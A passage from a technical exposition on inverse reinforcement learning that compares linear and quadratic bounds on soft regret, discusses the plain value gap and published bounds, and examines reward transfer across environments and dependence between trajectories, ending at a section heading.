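Applying this from the first step to the last gives the soft regret as β times the sum of the divergences in the states the learner visits. The transition probabilities are the same for both policies and cancel from the ratio of trajectory probabilities, so the sum equals the divergence between the two distributions over trajectories:

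soft regret = β·KL(P_π̂, P_π).

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove this identity in general, including for infinite sets of states and actions. It holds exactly for reward errors of any size, and these errors affect the soft regret only through the policy.

An infinite reward error can therefore reduce the policy's value very little. In the two-action example with θ = 1 and β = 0.1, most samples of 1,000 choices give an infinite estimate of θ. The learner then always takes the first action, which the demonstrator takes with probability 0.999955. The soft regret is 0.1 × log(1/0.999955), or about 0.0000045, while the linear bound is infinite.

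### The gap between a curve and its tangent

The same quantity has a geometric form that leads to a better bound. For a fixed policy, θ·φ(π̂) + β·Ent(π̂) is a linear function of θ. It equals the optimal soft value J at θ̂, where π̂ is soft-optimal, and lies on or below J everywhere else. Its slope is φ(π̂), which is also the gradient of J at θ̂, so it is the tangent to J at that point. The soft regret is the height of J above this tangent at the true weights:

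soft regret = J(θ) − J(θ̂) − (θ − θ̂)·∇J(θ̂).

The soft regret is the error of a first-order expansion of the optimal soft value in the reward. Because that value is a smooth function of the reward, the regret grows roughly with the square of a small reward error. Doubling such an error roughly quadruples the soft regret but only doubles the linear bound.

Most of the looseness comes from replacing the length of φ(π) − φ(π̂) with its largest possible value, 2B_φ. If two weight vectors are close and β is not too small, their policies have similar features, and the difference in features is roughly proportional to the error in the weights. The product of the two therefore scales roughly with the square of the weight error. The three-bracket argument also drops its middle bracket, but this only about doubles the result. That bracket is minus the loss from using the demonstrator's policy under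 the recovered reward, and for small errors this loss nearly equals the soft regret.

To turn this into a bound, let Δ = θ − θ̂ and write the expansion error as an integral of the curvature along the line from θ̂ to θ:

soft regret = ∫₀¹ (1 − u) Δ·H(θ̂ + uΔ)Δ du.

At any weights, the curvature in the direction Δ is 1/β times the sum of the mean squared advantages of the reward Δ·φ. This sum is the part of the variance of Δ·φ(τ) that comes from the demonstrator's choices, so it cannot exceed the whole variance. The variance is at most the mean square, which is at most B_φ²‖Δ‖². Since the weights 1 − u integrate to one half,

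soft regret ≤ B_φ² ‖θ − θ̂‖² / (2β).

The ingredients are in the fast-rate paper, but this bound and its comparison with the linear one are direct calculations. Both bounds always hold, with random transitions as well as deterministic ones. They are equal when

‖θ − θ̂‖ = 4β/B_φ,

and the quadratic bound is smaller below that. As β shrinks, the crossover moves toward zero. In the limit of a learner that maximises reward alone, J has corners where the best action changes, and a small error can cause a loss of the same order as the error.

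The quadratic bound still assumes the largest possible curvature. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour use the actual curvature and show that, near θ̂, the soft regret is between 0.37 and 0.72 times Δ·H(θ̂)Δ, compared with 0.5 times in the second-order expansion. These bounds hold if the curvature-weighted error, √(Δ·H(θ̂)Δ), is at most β√λ/B_A, where λ is the smallest eigenvalue of H(θ̂).

The bounds exceed the soft regret by the most where choices reveal little about the reward. In the two-action example with β = 1, a true weight of 5 and an estimate of 6 give a linear bound of 2 and a quadratic bound of 0.5, but the soft regret is 0.0018.

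### The bounds in numbers

At θ = β = 1, the standard error of θ̂ after 1,000 choices is 0.071. For an error of this size, the linear bound is 0.14 and the quadratic bound is 0.0025. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour apply classical large-sample theory, under which the min-max loss exceeds its minimum by d*/(2n) on average, where d* is the effective dimension. With deterministic dynamics and a well-specified model, this excess is βd/(2n), or 0.0005 here. The excess loss is β·KL(P_π, P_π̂), which has the two policies in the opposite order from the soft regret, but the two divergences agree to leading order in 1/n.

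The table also includes a larger sample and a case where the demonstrator makes the same choice 50 times in each of 20 trajectories, for the same total of 1,000 choices. The values are calculated directly from the large-sample formulas, with both bounds evaluated at one standard error. The last row is the root mean square of the plain value gap.

| | 1,000 single choices | 100,000 single choices | 20 trajectories of 50 choices |
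|---|---|---|---|
| Standard error of θ̂ | 0.071 | 0.0071 | 0.071 |
| Linear bound on soft regret | 0.14 | 0.014 | 7.1 |
| Quadratic bound on soft regret | 0.0025 | 0.000025 | 6.4 |
| Expected soft regret | 0.0005 | 0.000005 | 0.025 |
| Typical plain value gap | 0.014 | 0.0014 | 0.70 |

For single choices, the linear bound is nearly 300 times the expected soft regret after 1,000 choices and nearly 3,000 times after 100,000. The quadratic bound stays about five times too large because it uses B_φ² = 1 instead of the feature's true variance, 0.197.

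The quadratic bound is much less useful for the longer trajectories, where it gives 6.4 and the actual loss is 0.025. Here B_φ is 50, and B_φ² = 2,500 would be the right order of magnitude for the variance of the feature returns only if all 50 choices in a trajectory tended to go the same way. The choices are independent, so the variance is only 50 × 0.197 ≈ 9.8. With that variance, the second-order formula gives 0.025. For long trajectories, estimating this variance or the curvature matrix itself is therefore better than relying on B_φ.

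### Why the plain value gap is larger

After 1,000 choices, the plain value gap is typically 28 times the soft regret, and the ratio grows with more data. This is because the demonstrator's policy maximises reward plus β times entropy, not reward alone. A small change in the policy therefore has no first-order effect on the soft value. It does raise or lower expected reward to first order, but β times entropy changes by almost exactly the same amount in the opposite direction.

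Suppose the demonstrator takes the first action in 745 of 1,000 choices, about one standard error above the expected 731. The learner then takes it with probability 0.745. It earns 0.0139 more than the demonstrator on average, so the plain value gap is −0.0139, but its entropy is 0.0144 lower. The soft regret is therefore 0.0144 − 0.0139 = 0.0005. If the count is 717, the learner earns 0.0141 less and has 0.0136 more entropy, so the soft regret is again 0.0005.

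The reward error shrinks as 1/√n. The soft regret depends on the square of that error, so it shrinks as 1/n. To first order, the plain value gap is θ·H(θ)(θ − θ̂), which is linear in the error and zero only for errors in particular directions, so the gap generally shrinks as 1/√n.

In this example, the plain value gap is about as likely to be a gain as a loss. When the fitted policy matches the observed features, the gap is θ·(φ(π) − φ̂), which averages to zero over repeated samples. The 1/√n rate describes how much the gap varies from sample to sample, not a systematic loss.

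The bound 2Tε does not apply to the plain value gap, which can be larger. Suppose that one action has a reward of 6.91, 1,000 others have a reward of 0, and β = 1. The demonstrator takes the good action half the time, because the number of alternatives offsets their low reward. If the learned reward is 0.1 too low for the good action and 0.1 too high for the others, the learner takes the good action 45% of the time. It loses 0.34 in expected reward, which exceeds the 2Tε of 0.2, although its soft regret is only 0.005.

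A bound that does apply follows from the soft regret. If the total true reward of a trajectory always lies in an interval of length R, the plain value gap is at most R times the total variation distance between the two distributions over trajectories, that is, the largest difference in the probability they give to any event. Pinsker's inequality bounds this distance by √(KL/2). The quadratic argument also works with worst-case errors, because the total reward error along a trajectory lies between −Tε and Tε and its variance is at most T²ε². The divergence is therefore at most T²ε²/(2β²), and

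plain value gap ≤ R·Tε/(2β).

In the example with 1,001 actions, this gives 0.345, barely above the actual loss of 0.344. This too is a direct calculation, not a published theorem.

### Which loss matters?

If the demonstrator's randomness consists of mistakes, the entropy has no value, and the plain value gap is the relevant loss. A learner may then do better to ignore entropy and maximise the recovered reward. After 1,000 choices in the example, the estimate almost certainly has the right sign, so this learner always takes the first action and earns 1, while the demonstrator earns 0.731.

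Under the economists' interpretation, the entropy term is the average benefit of being able to pick an action when its private shock is favourable. Soft regret therefore measures a real loss only for someone who sees the shocks and weighs them against slightly wrong rewards. A machine that reproduces the person's choice frequencies without seeing the shocks provides none of that benefit. In the example, the person would lose β·Ent(π) = 0.58 by handing the choice to such a machine, even if the recovered reward were perfect.

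### Published bounds on the plain value gap

Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, bound the plain value gap of any imitator whose trajectories are distributed nearly like the demonstrator's. They measure the distance between the two distributions by the squared Hellinger distance D² = Σ_τ (√P_π(τ) − √P_π̂(τ))², which never exceeds the Kullback–Leibler divergence and is about half of it when the distributions are close. If the total reward lies between 0 and R, with R ≥ 1, then for any small ε > 0

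plain value gap ≤ √(6σ²D²) + O(R log(R/ε))·D² + ε.

Here ε is a free constant, not a reward error, and σ² is the sum over steps of the mean squared advantage, computed for the true reward under the demonstrator's policy. The quantity σ² measures how much the demonstrator's random choices make the outcome vary.

The square root can be traced to the first-order term of the plain value gap. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, |θ·H(θ)Δ| is at most the square root of θ·H(θ)θ times Δ·H(θ)Δ. The first factor equals σ²/β and the second is approximately twice the soft regret, or 2β·KL, so to first order

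|plain value gap| ≤ √(2σ²·KL).

In the two-action example, σ² = 0.197 and KL = 0.0005, which gives 0.014, the same as the typical gap in the table. With only one weight, the inequality is an equality. The leading term of the published bound is 0.017, so its constant of 6 makes the bound only slightly looser. The theorem is also far more general than this shortcut, since it holds for large errors and doesn't require a linear reward or a soft-optimal demonstrator.

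For a deterministic demonstrator, σ² is zero and the slow term disappears. Foster and colleagues prove that the value gap is then at most 4R·D², which shrinks as 1/n. They first show that the gap is at most R times the probability that two people, one following each policy through the same states, would choose different actions at least once. If the demonstrator is deterministic, this probability is at most 4D². The argument fails for a random demonstrator because two independent draws from the same policy can differ. In the two-action example, they differ 39% of the time even if the learner's policy is perfect.

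When the learner uses behaviour cloning over a finite class of |Π| policies that contains the demonstrator's, Foster and colleagues obtain, with probability at least 1 − δ, a gap of order

√(σ² log(|Π|/δ)/n) + R log(n)·log(|Π|/δ)/n.

The bound does not depend explicitly on the length of the trajectory. Foster and colleagues show that σ² is at most the variance of the total reward, and so at most R². If the total reward is at most 1, the bound is the same for 10 steps as for 10,000, provided that the number of policies in the class does not grow with the length. If each step can give a reward of up to 1, then R = T, and in the worst case the number of trajectories needed for a given accuracy grows as T². They also prove that the dependence on σ² cannot be improved in general, even on problems with three states and two actions and even if the learner can ask the demonstrator for advice during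 training. Many problems need fewer trajectories than the worst case. In the example with 50 choices per trajectory, σ² is 9.8, far below R² = 2,500.

They also tested how length affects the loss in two simulated tasks, a walking robot and the Atari game BeamRider. They trained an expert by reinforcement learning, cloned it from recordings of different lengths and normalised the total reward. For a given number of recordings, the clone's loss was about the same at every length in the walking task and fell slightly with length in BeamRider. This supports the conclusion that the loss need not grow by a factor of T, although the experiments did not use a recovered reward.

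Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour take a different route that doesn't require the two trajectory distributions to be close. In an appendix they assume only that the true reward is linear in the features, with weights no longer than B_θ. The demonstrator can follow any policy. The min-max estimator is equivalent to choosing the policy that minimises the largest value gap, over all allowed rewards, between the recordings and the policy, minus β times the policy's entropy. Comparing the learner's policy with the demonstrator's by this criterion gives, with probability at least 1 − δ,

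plain value gap ≤ β·Δ_H + 2B_θ (√(2 tr(Σ) log(2/δ)/n) + 4B_φ log(2/δ)/n).

Σ is the covariance matrix of the demonstrator's feature returns, and Δ_H is the largest possible difference in entropy between two policies, which is T log |A| if there are |A| actions at each of T steps.

The term β·Δ_H does not shrink with more data. In the two-action example with B_θ = 2 and 95% confidence, this term is 0.69 and the rest of the bound is 0.21. Their sum exceeds 0.731, the most that any policy could lose, so the bound is uninformative in this case.

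The term can still represent a real loss. Suppose the demonstrator always takes the first action and B_θ = β = 1. The best fit is at the limit, θ̂ = 1, so the learner takes the first action only 73% of the time. If the true reward of the first action is 1, the learner loses 0.27 however many demonstrations it has.

If B_θ does not bind, there is no such loss. The expression in parentheses in their bound limits how far the average features φ̂ stray from φ(π). Multiplied by the length of θ, it limits the plain value gap θ·(φ(π) − φ̂), which gives a bound of 0.053 in the example, without the entropy term or the factor of 2.

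Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour suggest choosing β proportional to 1/√n, so that the extra term shrinks at the same rate as the sampling error, or setting β to zero. This works because a lower β scales down the fitted weights and makes them less likely to reach the limit. This change in scale doesn't matter if the goal is only to imitate the demonstrator.

Their bound is most useful when the demonstrator fits the model badly. They cite a 2025 result by Max Simchowitz and colleagues that, in tasks with continuous actions, the errors of behaviour cloning and similar methods can grow exponentially with the number of steps in the worst case. A learner that knows the transition probabilities and compares total feature counts avoids this exponential growth, as long as the true reward lies in the assumed class and the recordings give accurate feature averages.

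### When to use the simulation lemma

The simulation lemma is the right tool when an analyst knows only a worst-case bound on the reward error and wants to predict the value of an arbitrary policy, such as one written by hand or trained for another purpose. The curvature arguments don't help there because they compare policies that are soft-optimal for the two rewards. For a fixed policy, a change in the reward has a first-order effect on value, and Tε is the best possible bound.

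The lemma also suits a learner that maximises the recovered reward without an entropy term. No quadratic bound can replace 2Tε for that learner, because the optimal value has corners, where it is not differentiable in the reward.

If the worst-case reward error is ε, the soft regret over T steps is at most 2Tε and also at most T²ε²/(2β). The quadratic bound is smaller only if Tε is below 4β. With T = 100, β = 1 and ε = 0.1, the linear bound is 20 and the quadratic bound is 50. If ε falls to 0.01, the linear bound is 2 and the quadratic bound is 0.5.

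Demonstrations alone rarely provide such a worst-case limit, because they reveal little about actions that the demonstrator avoids.

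## Does the guarantee hold when the reward is used in a different environment?

So far the learner has acted in the same environment as the demonstrator, but people often recover a reward to use it in a different one. *Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hao, van der Laan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of drivers who demonstrate on a closed test track for a controller that has to drive on city streets.

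The difficulty comes from potential shaping. Suppose the recovered reward reproduces the demonstrator's policy exactly, so that it equals the true reward r plus a shaping term f(s) − γ E_old[f(s')], where E_old averages over the next state under the old transitions. Adding and subtracting the same average under the new transitions gives

r̂(s, a) = r(s, a) + {f(s) − γ E_new[f(s')]} + γ (E_new[f(s')] − E_old[f(s')]).

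The part in braces is a shaping term in the new environment, so it doesn't affect the policy there, but the last part can affect it. Let ε_P be the largest total absolute difference between the old and new next-state probabilities for any state and action, and let F be the difference between the largest and smallest values of f. The last part is at most γFε_P/2 in size. By the simulation lemma for rewards, the soft regret in the new environment is therefore at most γFε_P/(1 − γ), but demonstrations in the old environment don't limit F.

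### A perfect fit that fails

In the earlier two-state example, with β = 1 and γ = 0.9, the first action leads to x and the second to y. The true reward is the plain one, which is 1 for the first action, but the learner has recovered the shaped reward, with f(x) = 0 and f(y) = −10. The learner's soft regret in the original environment is zero.

If each action has the other action's effect with probability q, the last part of the formula is −9q for the first action and +9q for the second, in both states. The learner's log-odds for the first action therefore fall from 1 to 1 − 18q, while the correct log-odds remain 1.

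| q | Learner's probability of the first action | Soft regret |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.731 | 0 |
| 0.01 | 0.694 | 0.034 |
| 0.05 | 0.525 | 0.96 |
| 0.1 | 0.310 | 3.84 |
| 1 | 0.00000004 | 13.13 |

When the two actions swap effects completely, the learner almost never takes the only action that gives a reward. This is the worst possible result, because the optimal soft value is 13.13 and no policy can have a value below zero.

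Picking a representative by convention reduces the soft regret here but doesn't eliminate it. The least-squares reward differs from the plain one by a much smaller f, and its soft regret after a complete swap is 0.95.

A linear model with few features can fail in the opposite direction. In the earlier case where the shaped reward was the true one and the only feature marked the first action, the fit converged to the plain reward. After a complete swap, that learner takes the first action 73% of the time, though it should almost never take it. Its soft regret is 118.

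### Two environments or two discount factors

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2023) showed that a learned reward can transfer to new transition probabilities in general only if it equals the true reward up to an added constant. The constant is harmless because it adds the same amount to every policy's return.

Observing the same demonstrator, with the same reward, in a second environment can determine the reward up to a constant. Call the set of all shaping terms for an environment its shaping space. Unlimited data from one environment determine the reward only up to an element of that environment's shaping space. Unlimited data from both determine it up to an element that the two spaces share. The shared elements always include the constants, since a constant f gives a constant shaping term. Each space has S dimensions, one for each state, so the reward is determined up to a constant exactly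 when the two spaces together span 2S − 1 dimensions. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch obtained this kind of result in 2021, and Paul Rolland and colleagues stated it as a rank condition in 2022.

The result for two discount factors follows from a short calculation. Suppose that the transitions stay the same and the demonstrator uses first γ and then γ′. A shaping term common to both cases satisfies

f(s) − γ E[f(s') | s, a] = g(s) − γ′ E[g(s') | s, a]

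for some functions f and g. With h = γf − γ′g, this becomes f(s) − g(s) = E[h(s') | s, a]. The left side doesn't depend on the action, so the expected value of h at the next state can't either. If only constant functions have this property, then h is a constant c and f − g = c. Substituting g = f − c into the definition of h gives (γ − γ′)f = (1 − γ′)c, so f is constant too and the reward is determined up to a constant.

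Conversely, the reward remains ambiguous if some non-constant h has an expected next value that actions cannot influence. For example, a driver's choices don't affect whether it rains, so demonstrations under two discount factors cannot show whether the driver likes rain. This ambiguity would matter only in an environment where actions did affect the weather.

### How different do the environments have to be?

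With finite data, meeting the rank condition isn't enough to ensure that the recovered reward transfers to a different environment. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2024), in *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give an example with two states, where the true reward is 0 in state 0 and 1 in state 1. In the first training environment, the next state is 0 with probability 0.75 whatever the demonstrator does. In the second, that probability is 0.25, except that one action in state 0 raises it by a small amount b. The rank condition holds for every positive b, but the demonstrator has almost no influence on the next state and so chooses almost at random. A reward with the opposite sign explains that behavior nearly as well.

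The consequences appear in a third environment, where state 1 is permanent and one of the two actions in state 0 keeps the learner there. A learner with the reversed reward stays in state 0 about 96% of the time at each step, and its soft regret is 4.81, averaged over the two starting states. (The paper's printed rule for this environment differs slightly and would give about 1.14. The published figure of 4.81 matches the rule described here.)

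Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour therefore replace the yes-or-no condition with ϑ, the smallest angle between a direction in one shaping space and a direction in the other, after removing the constants that the two spaces share. The paper calls ϑ the second principal angle, because the shared constants make the first one zero. The rank condition requires only that ϑ be positive.

The argument has three steps. The first uses a two-sided bound on the soft regret within a single environment. If D is the Euclidean distance between two rewards after removing that environment's shaping terms, then

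(σ/2) D² ≤ soft regret ≤ D²/(2κ)

for two positive constants σ and κ. So if the demonstrator's policy is within ε̂ of optimal for the recovered reward in both training environments, the reward error lies within √(2ε̂/σ) of each shaping space.

The second step is geometric. The angles that the error vector makes with the two shaping spaces must add up to at least ϑ, so at least one of them is ϑ/2 or more. The vector's distance from that space is its length times the sine of the angle. Its length, ignoring constants, is therefore at most √(2ε̂/σ)/sin(ϑ/2). The last step applies the upper half of the two-sided bound in the new environment, and the result is

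soft regret in any environment ≤ ε̂ / (κ σ sin²(ϑ/2)).

In the two-state example one can calculate the angle directly. The table pairs the original environment with four possible second ones.

| Second training environment | Angle ϑ | 1/sin²(ϑ/2) |
|---|---|---|
| Actions swapped | 84° | 2.2 |
| Same transitions, discount factor 0.5 | 15° | 56 |
| Actions have the wrong effect 10% of the time | 6.2° | 340 |
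| Actions have the wrong effect 1% of the time | 0.57° | 40,000 |

A second environment that differs only slightly from the first therefore helps little, although it would determine the reward perfectly with unlimited data.

The other constants in the bound are much worse. The bound assumes that every policy visits every state with at least some minimum frequency, and with entropy regularization its constant contains the factor exp(2R/(β(1 − γ))), where R is the largest possible reward. As before, the exponential arises because a demonstrator with a low temperature hardly ever takes the worse actions. With two states, two actions, γ = 0.9, β = 1 and rewards whose absolute values sum to at most 1, the bound multiplies ε̂ by more than 10¹⁶ even at the best possible angle. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour acknowledge that the constants tend to be large and describe the result as a sufficient condition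 for the worst case.

In their experiment, two simulated demonstrators crossed a grid, each with wind from a different fixed direction that pushed them off course with a probability between 0.01 and 1. Raising this probability made the two environments more different and increased the angle. With between 1,000 and 1,000,000 demonstrations from each demonstrator, the recovered reward came closer to the true one as the angle grew. It also performed better in two new environments, one with a third wind direction and one with no wind but rearranged controls.

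With only one training environment, the same paper gives a weaker guarantee for new environments whose shaping spaces are close to the original's. Its bound contains a term proportional to the squared sine of the largest angle between the two spaces, and more data doesn't reduce this term. Large changes in the transition probabilities can still be harmless. In the example with states 0 and 1, changing the probability from 0.75 to 0.25 leaves the shaping space unchanged, because the next state doesn't depend on the action in either case.

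### Choosing where to observe the demonstrator

For linear rewards, the curvature matrix gives a more practical way to combine environments. The min-max losses from several environments add up, and so do their curvature matrices. A direction in weight space with zero curvature in one environment can have positive curvature in another.

Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, use this to choose the environment for the next demonstration. Let H_sum be the curvature accumulated so far and H_P the curvature in environment P. Near the true weights, the soft regret in P is of order Δ·H_P Δ, where Δ is the error in the weights, while the data control Δ·H_sum Δ. The largest possible ratio of Δ·H_P Δ to Δ·H_sum Δ, over all nonzero Δ, measures how poorly the data constrain the weight errors that cause regret in P. After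 a warm-up that cycles through the available environments, the method always requests the next demonstration in the environment with the largest estimated ratio.

After the warm-up, the soft regret in every training environment is guaranteed to be at most of order d*·d_U/n, up to logarithms. Here n is the total number of trajectories, d_U is the number of weight directions that at least one training environment reveals, and d* is the effective dimension, adapted to several environments. The number of training environments affects only the length of the warm-up. In a new environment, the bound has an extra term of order g·B_θ², which more demonstrations in the training environments do not reduce. Here g is the new environment's largest curvature in directions that no training environment reveals.

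Villin and colleagues ran experiments on random decision processes with 20 states and 5 actions. They gave each method 100 trajectories from a set of ten environments that differed to varying degrees, then measured the worst soft regret over 1,000 unseen environments. The worst regret was 0.126 when they chose environments actively from the start, 0.136 when they did so after a warm-up, and 0.196 when they used the environments in turn. A reward learned in a single environment had a worst soft regret of 0.244. Behaviour cloning, also in a single environment, did better at 0.200, so a reward from one environment can transfer worse than a direct copy of the policy.

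In a second test with 100 random mazes, active selection needed 20 trajectories to reach the accuracy that taking turns reached with 100 trajectories. Active selection often chose mazes with unreachable goals. In an open maze of this kind, the demonstrator wanders at random, which shows that all the reachable cells have the same reward.

### Estimated transitions

A learner who has to estimate the new transition probabilities faces a second source of error, even with the right reward. The full simulation lemma covers both. Suppose that all rewards lie between 0 and 1, that the model's rewards are wrong by at most ε_R, and that its next-state probabilities differ from the true ones by at most ε_P in total absolute value. The value of any fixed policy is then wrong by at most

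ε_R/(1 − γ) + γε_P/(2(1 − γ)²).

To derive this, let e be the largest error in any state. The reward error in one step adds at most ε_R. The error in the next-state distribution shifts at most ε_P/2 of the probability between states whose values differ by at most 1/(1 − γ), so after discounting it adds at most γε_P/(2(1 − γ)). The error at the next state is at most e, so it adds at most γe. Hence e ≤ ε_R + γε_P/(2(1 − γ)) + γe, and solving for e gives the lemma.

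This recursion lets the model misplace another ε_P/2 of the probability at every step, so that over time it can misplace more than all of it. Lobel and Parr avoid this by tracking the overlap, the share of probability that the model and the true environment assign to the same states. Each step preserves at least a fraction 1 − ε_P/2 of the overlap, so after t steps it is at least (1 − ε_P/2)^t. Within the overlap the reward is wrong by at most ε_R, and outside it by at most 1. The error at step t is therefore at most 1 − (1 − ε_R)(1 − ε_P/2)^t, and the discounted sum is

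1/(1 − γ) − (1 − ε_R)/(1 − γ(1 − ε_P/2)).

The following values are for γ = 0.99 and ε_R = 0, where no value can exceed 100.

| ε_P | Original lemma | Tight bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 4.95 | 4.72 |
| 0.01 | 49.5 | 33.1 |
| 0.1 | 495 | 83.2 |

The original bound is the linear approximation to the tight one, so the two agree closely when the model is very accurate. To show that no smaller bound is possible, Lobel and Parr use a state that gives a reward of 1 and always leads back to itself. In the model, this state instead leads with probability ε_P/2 to a state that gives no reward and cannot be left. This has the same effect as lowering the discount factor from γ to γ(1 − ε_P/2).

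The tight bound is for rewards without entropy, but it can be extended to include it. For a fixed policy, β times the entropy in each state is an extra reward between 0 and β log |A|, and it is the same in the model and the true environment. Dividing the combined reward by M = 1 + β log |A| brings it back between 0 and 1, so the error in the soft value is at most M times the tight bound, with ε_R/M in place of ε_R. A policy that is soft-optimal in the model has a soft regret of at most twice this error bound.

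Errors in the estimate of the *old* transitions matter differently, because the analyst may use that estimate to compute the reward. If the estimated reward is f(s) + β log π(a | s) − γ E_est[f(s')], it differs from a compatible reward by γ(E_old[f(s')] − E_est[f(s')]). Planning with the same wrong model still reproduces π exactly, because the reward is compatible with π under that model. The analyst would therefore miss the mistake in the original environment and see its effects only after the transitions changed.

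Hao and colleagues study the case in which the learner has a sample of transitions from each environment. Like GenPQR, they identify the reward by assuming that its average under a reference policy is known. Estimating the reward first and then planning with it carries any error remaining from the first stage directly into the planning. They instead solve the equations for both environments together, and prove that this cancels the first-order effect of that error. Errors from the sampled transitions remain under both methods. Their analysis also requires the data from the old environment to cover the states and actions that the optimal policy visits in the new one. Lei Zhao, Mengdi Wang and Yu Bai gave transfer guarantees in 2023 for demonstrators who are optimal instead of soft-optimal, and these also depend on the two environments being similar.

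### A different temperature

The learner may also want to act more or less randomly than the demonstrator did. If the transitions stay the same and the recovered reward is exact up to shaping, the soft-optimal policy computed from it is correct at any temperature. Only the ratio of the new temperature to the demonstrator's matters, so Hao and colleagues set the demonstrator's temperature to 1 and measure the new one relative to it.

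The linear bound of 2ε/(1 − γ) still holds for an inexact reward at any temperature, if ε is measured after allowing for shaping in the new environment. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove this in an appendix to their 2024 paper, for any regulariser and for the case with none.

The much smaller quadratic losses do not carry over as easily to a different environment, because the data limit the errors that matter at the demonstrator's temperature. In the two-action example with θ = 1, β = 0.1 and B_θ = 2, most samples of 1,000 choices give an estimate of 2, which has a soft regret of only about 0.0000045 at the demonstrator's temperature. At a temperature of 1, the same estimate has a soft regret of 0.067, about 15,000 times as much.

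Lowering the temperature can also increase the loss. With a demonstrator at β = 10, the soft regret at that temperature averages about 0.005 after 1,000 choices. But a learner that maximises the recovered reward without entropy has about a 5% chance of always choosing the wrong action and losing 1 each time, so its average loss is about 0.05.

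## What happens to the bounds when trajectories are not independent?

The error bounds for the linear estimators assume n independent trajectories, but many real datasets don't meet this assumption. One car's log may run for months without a break, a single driver may supply hundreds of trips, or a demonstrator may still be learning the task. Using the raw number of steps or trips as n can then greatly overstate the precision of the estimates.

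Dependence between the steps of a single trajectory does not cause this problem. The fast-rate theorem of Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour requires independence only between trajectories. It takes the feature return φ(τ) of a whole trajectory as one observation, so the covariance matrix Σ of φ(τ) already includes every correlation within the trajectory. For example, a driver who joins a motorway tends to stay on it, which makes the features of successive steps strongly correlated.

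### Where the proof uses independence

Let π be the demonstrator's policy and θ* the parameter that the min-max estimator would fit with unlimited data. Finite data change the min-max loss only by the linear term −θ·(φ̂ − φ(π)). From this fact and the curvature of the loss, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour derive

‖θ̂ − θ*‖_H ≤ 1.6 ‖φ̂ − φ(π)‖_{H⁻¹}.

The left side is the curvature-weighted error, with H evaluated at θ*. On the right, ‖v‖_{H⁻¹} means √(v·H⁻¹v), and the inequality holds whenever this norm is small enough. Nothing so far involves probability, so the inequality also holds for dependent data.

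Independence enters in the next step, the concentration of average features. The proof applies a vector Bernstein inequality, which limits how far an average of independent random vectors strays from its mean. Without independence, that inequality no longer applies. A calculation of the average squared error shows what takes its place:

E‖φ̂ − φ(π)‖²_{H⁻¹} = tr(H⁻¹ Cov(φ̂)), with Cov(φ̂) = (1/n²) Σ_i Σ_j Cov(φ(τ_i), φ(τ_j)).

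For independent trajectories, only the n terms with i = j remain. Then Cov(φ̂) = Σ/n, and the expression becomes d*/n, the effective dimension divided by the number of trajectories. Dependence can add n(n − 1) further terms. If these are positive, the n trajectories are only as informative as a smaller number of independent ones, called the effective sample size.

### One long recording

With a single recording of N steps, n is 1 and the fast-rate theorem gives no useful bound. The natural alternative is to fit a policy whose long-run average features match the recording's average features per step. This works only if the demonstrator's states appear in the recording in roughly their long-run proportions.

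Suppose the demonstrator in the two-action example, with θ = β = 1, makes 10,000 choices in one recording. The feature also rises by one unit at every rainy step, whichever action the demonstrator chooses, and the weather switches between rain and dry with probability 0.01 per step. The learner's model includes both the effect of rain and the switching probability, so its expected fraction of rainy steps is ½. If p̂ is the observed fraction of first actions and r̂ the observed fraction of rainy steps, the min-max estimate is the log-odds of p̂ + r̂ − ½. More rain than expected therefore raises the estimate, just as if the demonstrator had chosen the first action more often.

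The weather changes with probability 0.01 at each step, so rain tends to persist. If it is raining now rather than dry, the expected number of rainy steps, counting the present one, is higher by 1 + 0.98 + 0.98² + … = 50. Each change of weather therefore shifts the expected total by 50, which contributes a variance of 50² × 0.01 × 0.99 = 24.75 per step. If a fresh coin toss decided the weather at each step, the variance would be 0.25 per step, or 99 times less. The 10,000 steps therefore measure the share of rain about as precisely as 101 independent steps would.

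The mixing time τ_mix expresses the same idea for a general chain. Belomestny and colleagues, who estimate the policy first and compute the reward from it, assume that from any starting state and action, the distribution after k steps differs from the long-run distribution by at most

(1/4)^⌊k/τ_mix⌋

in total variation distance, where ⌊·⌋ means rounding down. Every τ_mix steps, this limit falls by a factor of four. In the weather example τ_mix is 69, so N/τ_mix is 145, close to the effective sample size of 101. The two need not agree exactly, because the mixing time covers every function of the state while the effective sample size concerns one feature.

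Belomestny and colleagues also assume that the starting distribution is not too concentrated relative to the long-run one. This condition is mild for a finite problem, because it affects the bound only logarithmically, even if the recording starts in a very rare state. In a continuous state space where no single point has positive long-run probability, a recording that always starts from the same point would violate it.

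Under these assumptions and with N ≥ 2τ_mix, the statistical part of their squared reward error is of order τ_mix/N, where independent observations would give 1/N. The factor comes from a Bernstein inequality for Markov chains that Daniel Paulin published in 2015. For a bounded function f of the state and action with long-run variance Var(f), the probability that its sum over N steps deviates from its long-run expectation by at least t is at most a constant times

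exp(−t² / (32 τ_mix (N + 2τ_mix) Var(f) + 80 t τ_mix M)),

where M is the largest deviation of f from its mean. The usual inequality for independent observations has 2N Var(f) as the first term of the denominator. For large N, the Markov version therefore counts N steps as N/(16τ_mix) observations. That is about 9 in the weather example, far fewer than the actual 101, so the constant is cautious.

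### When the chain never mixes

Now suppose a coin toss at the start decides whether it is always dry or always rains. If it is always dry, the min-max estimate converges to −1.2, the log-odds of 0.731 − 0.5, which has the wrong sign. If it always rains, p̂ + r̂ − ½ converges to 1.231. No probability can exceed 1, so the estimate goes to the bound B_θ. Recording for longer doesn't help in either case. No finite τ_mix satisfies the assumption of Belomestny and colleagues, so their theorem doesn't apply.

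A learner can fix the problem in this example by using the observed starting weather in place of the coin toss, because the starting weather determines everything that follows. If the weather instead changes slowly, its starting state helps predict only about the first hundred steps.

For other chains that never mix, no estimator can recover the full reward. For example, a driver might live on an island with no toll roads and no bridge to a second island that has them. We can't learn how much this driver dislikes tolls, however long the recording, so if the reward must cover both islands, the error in the toll weight never shrinks.

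### Why the likelihood estimator depends less on mixing

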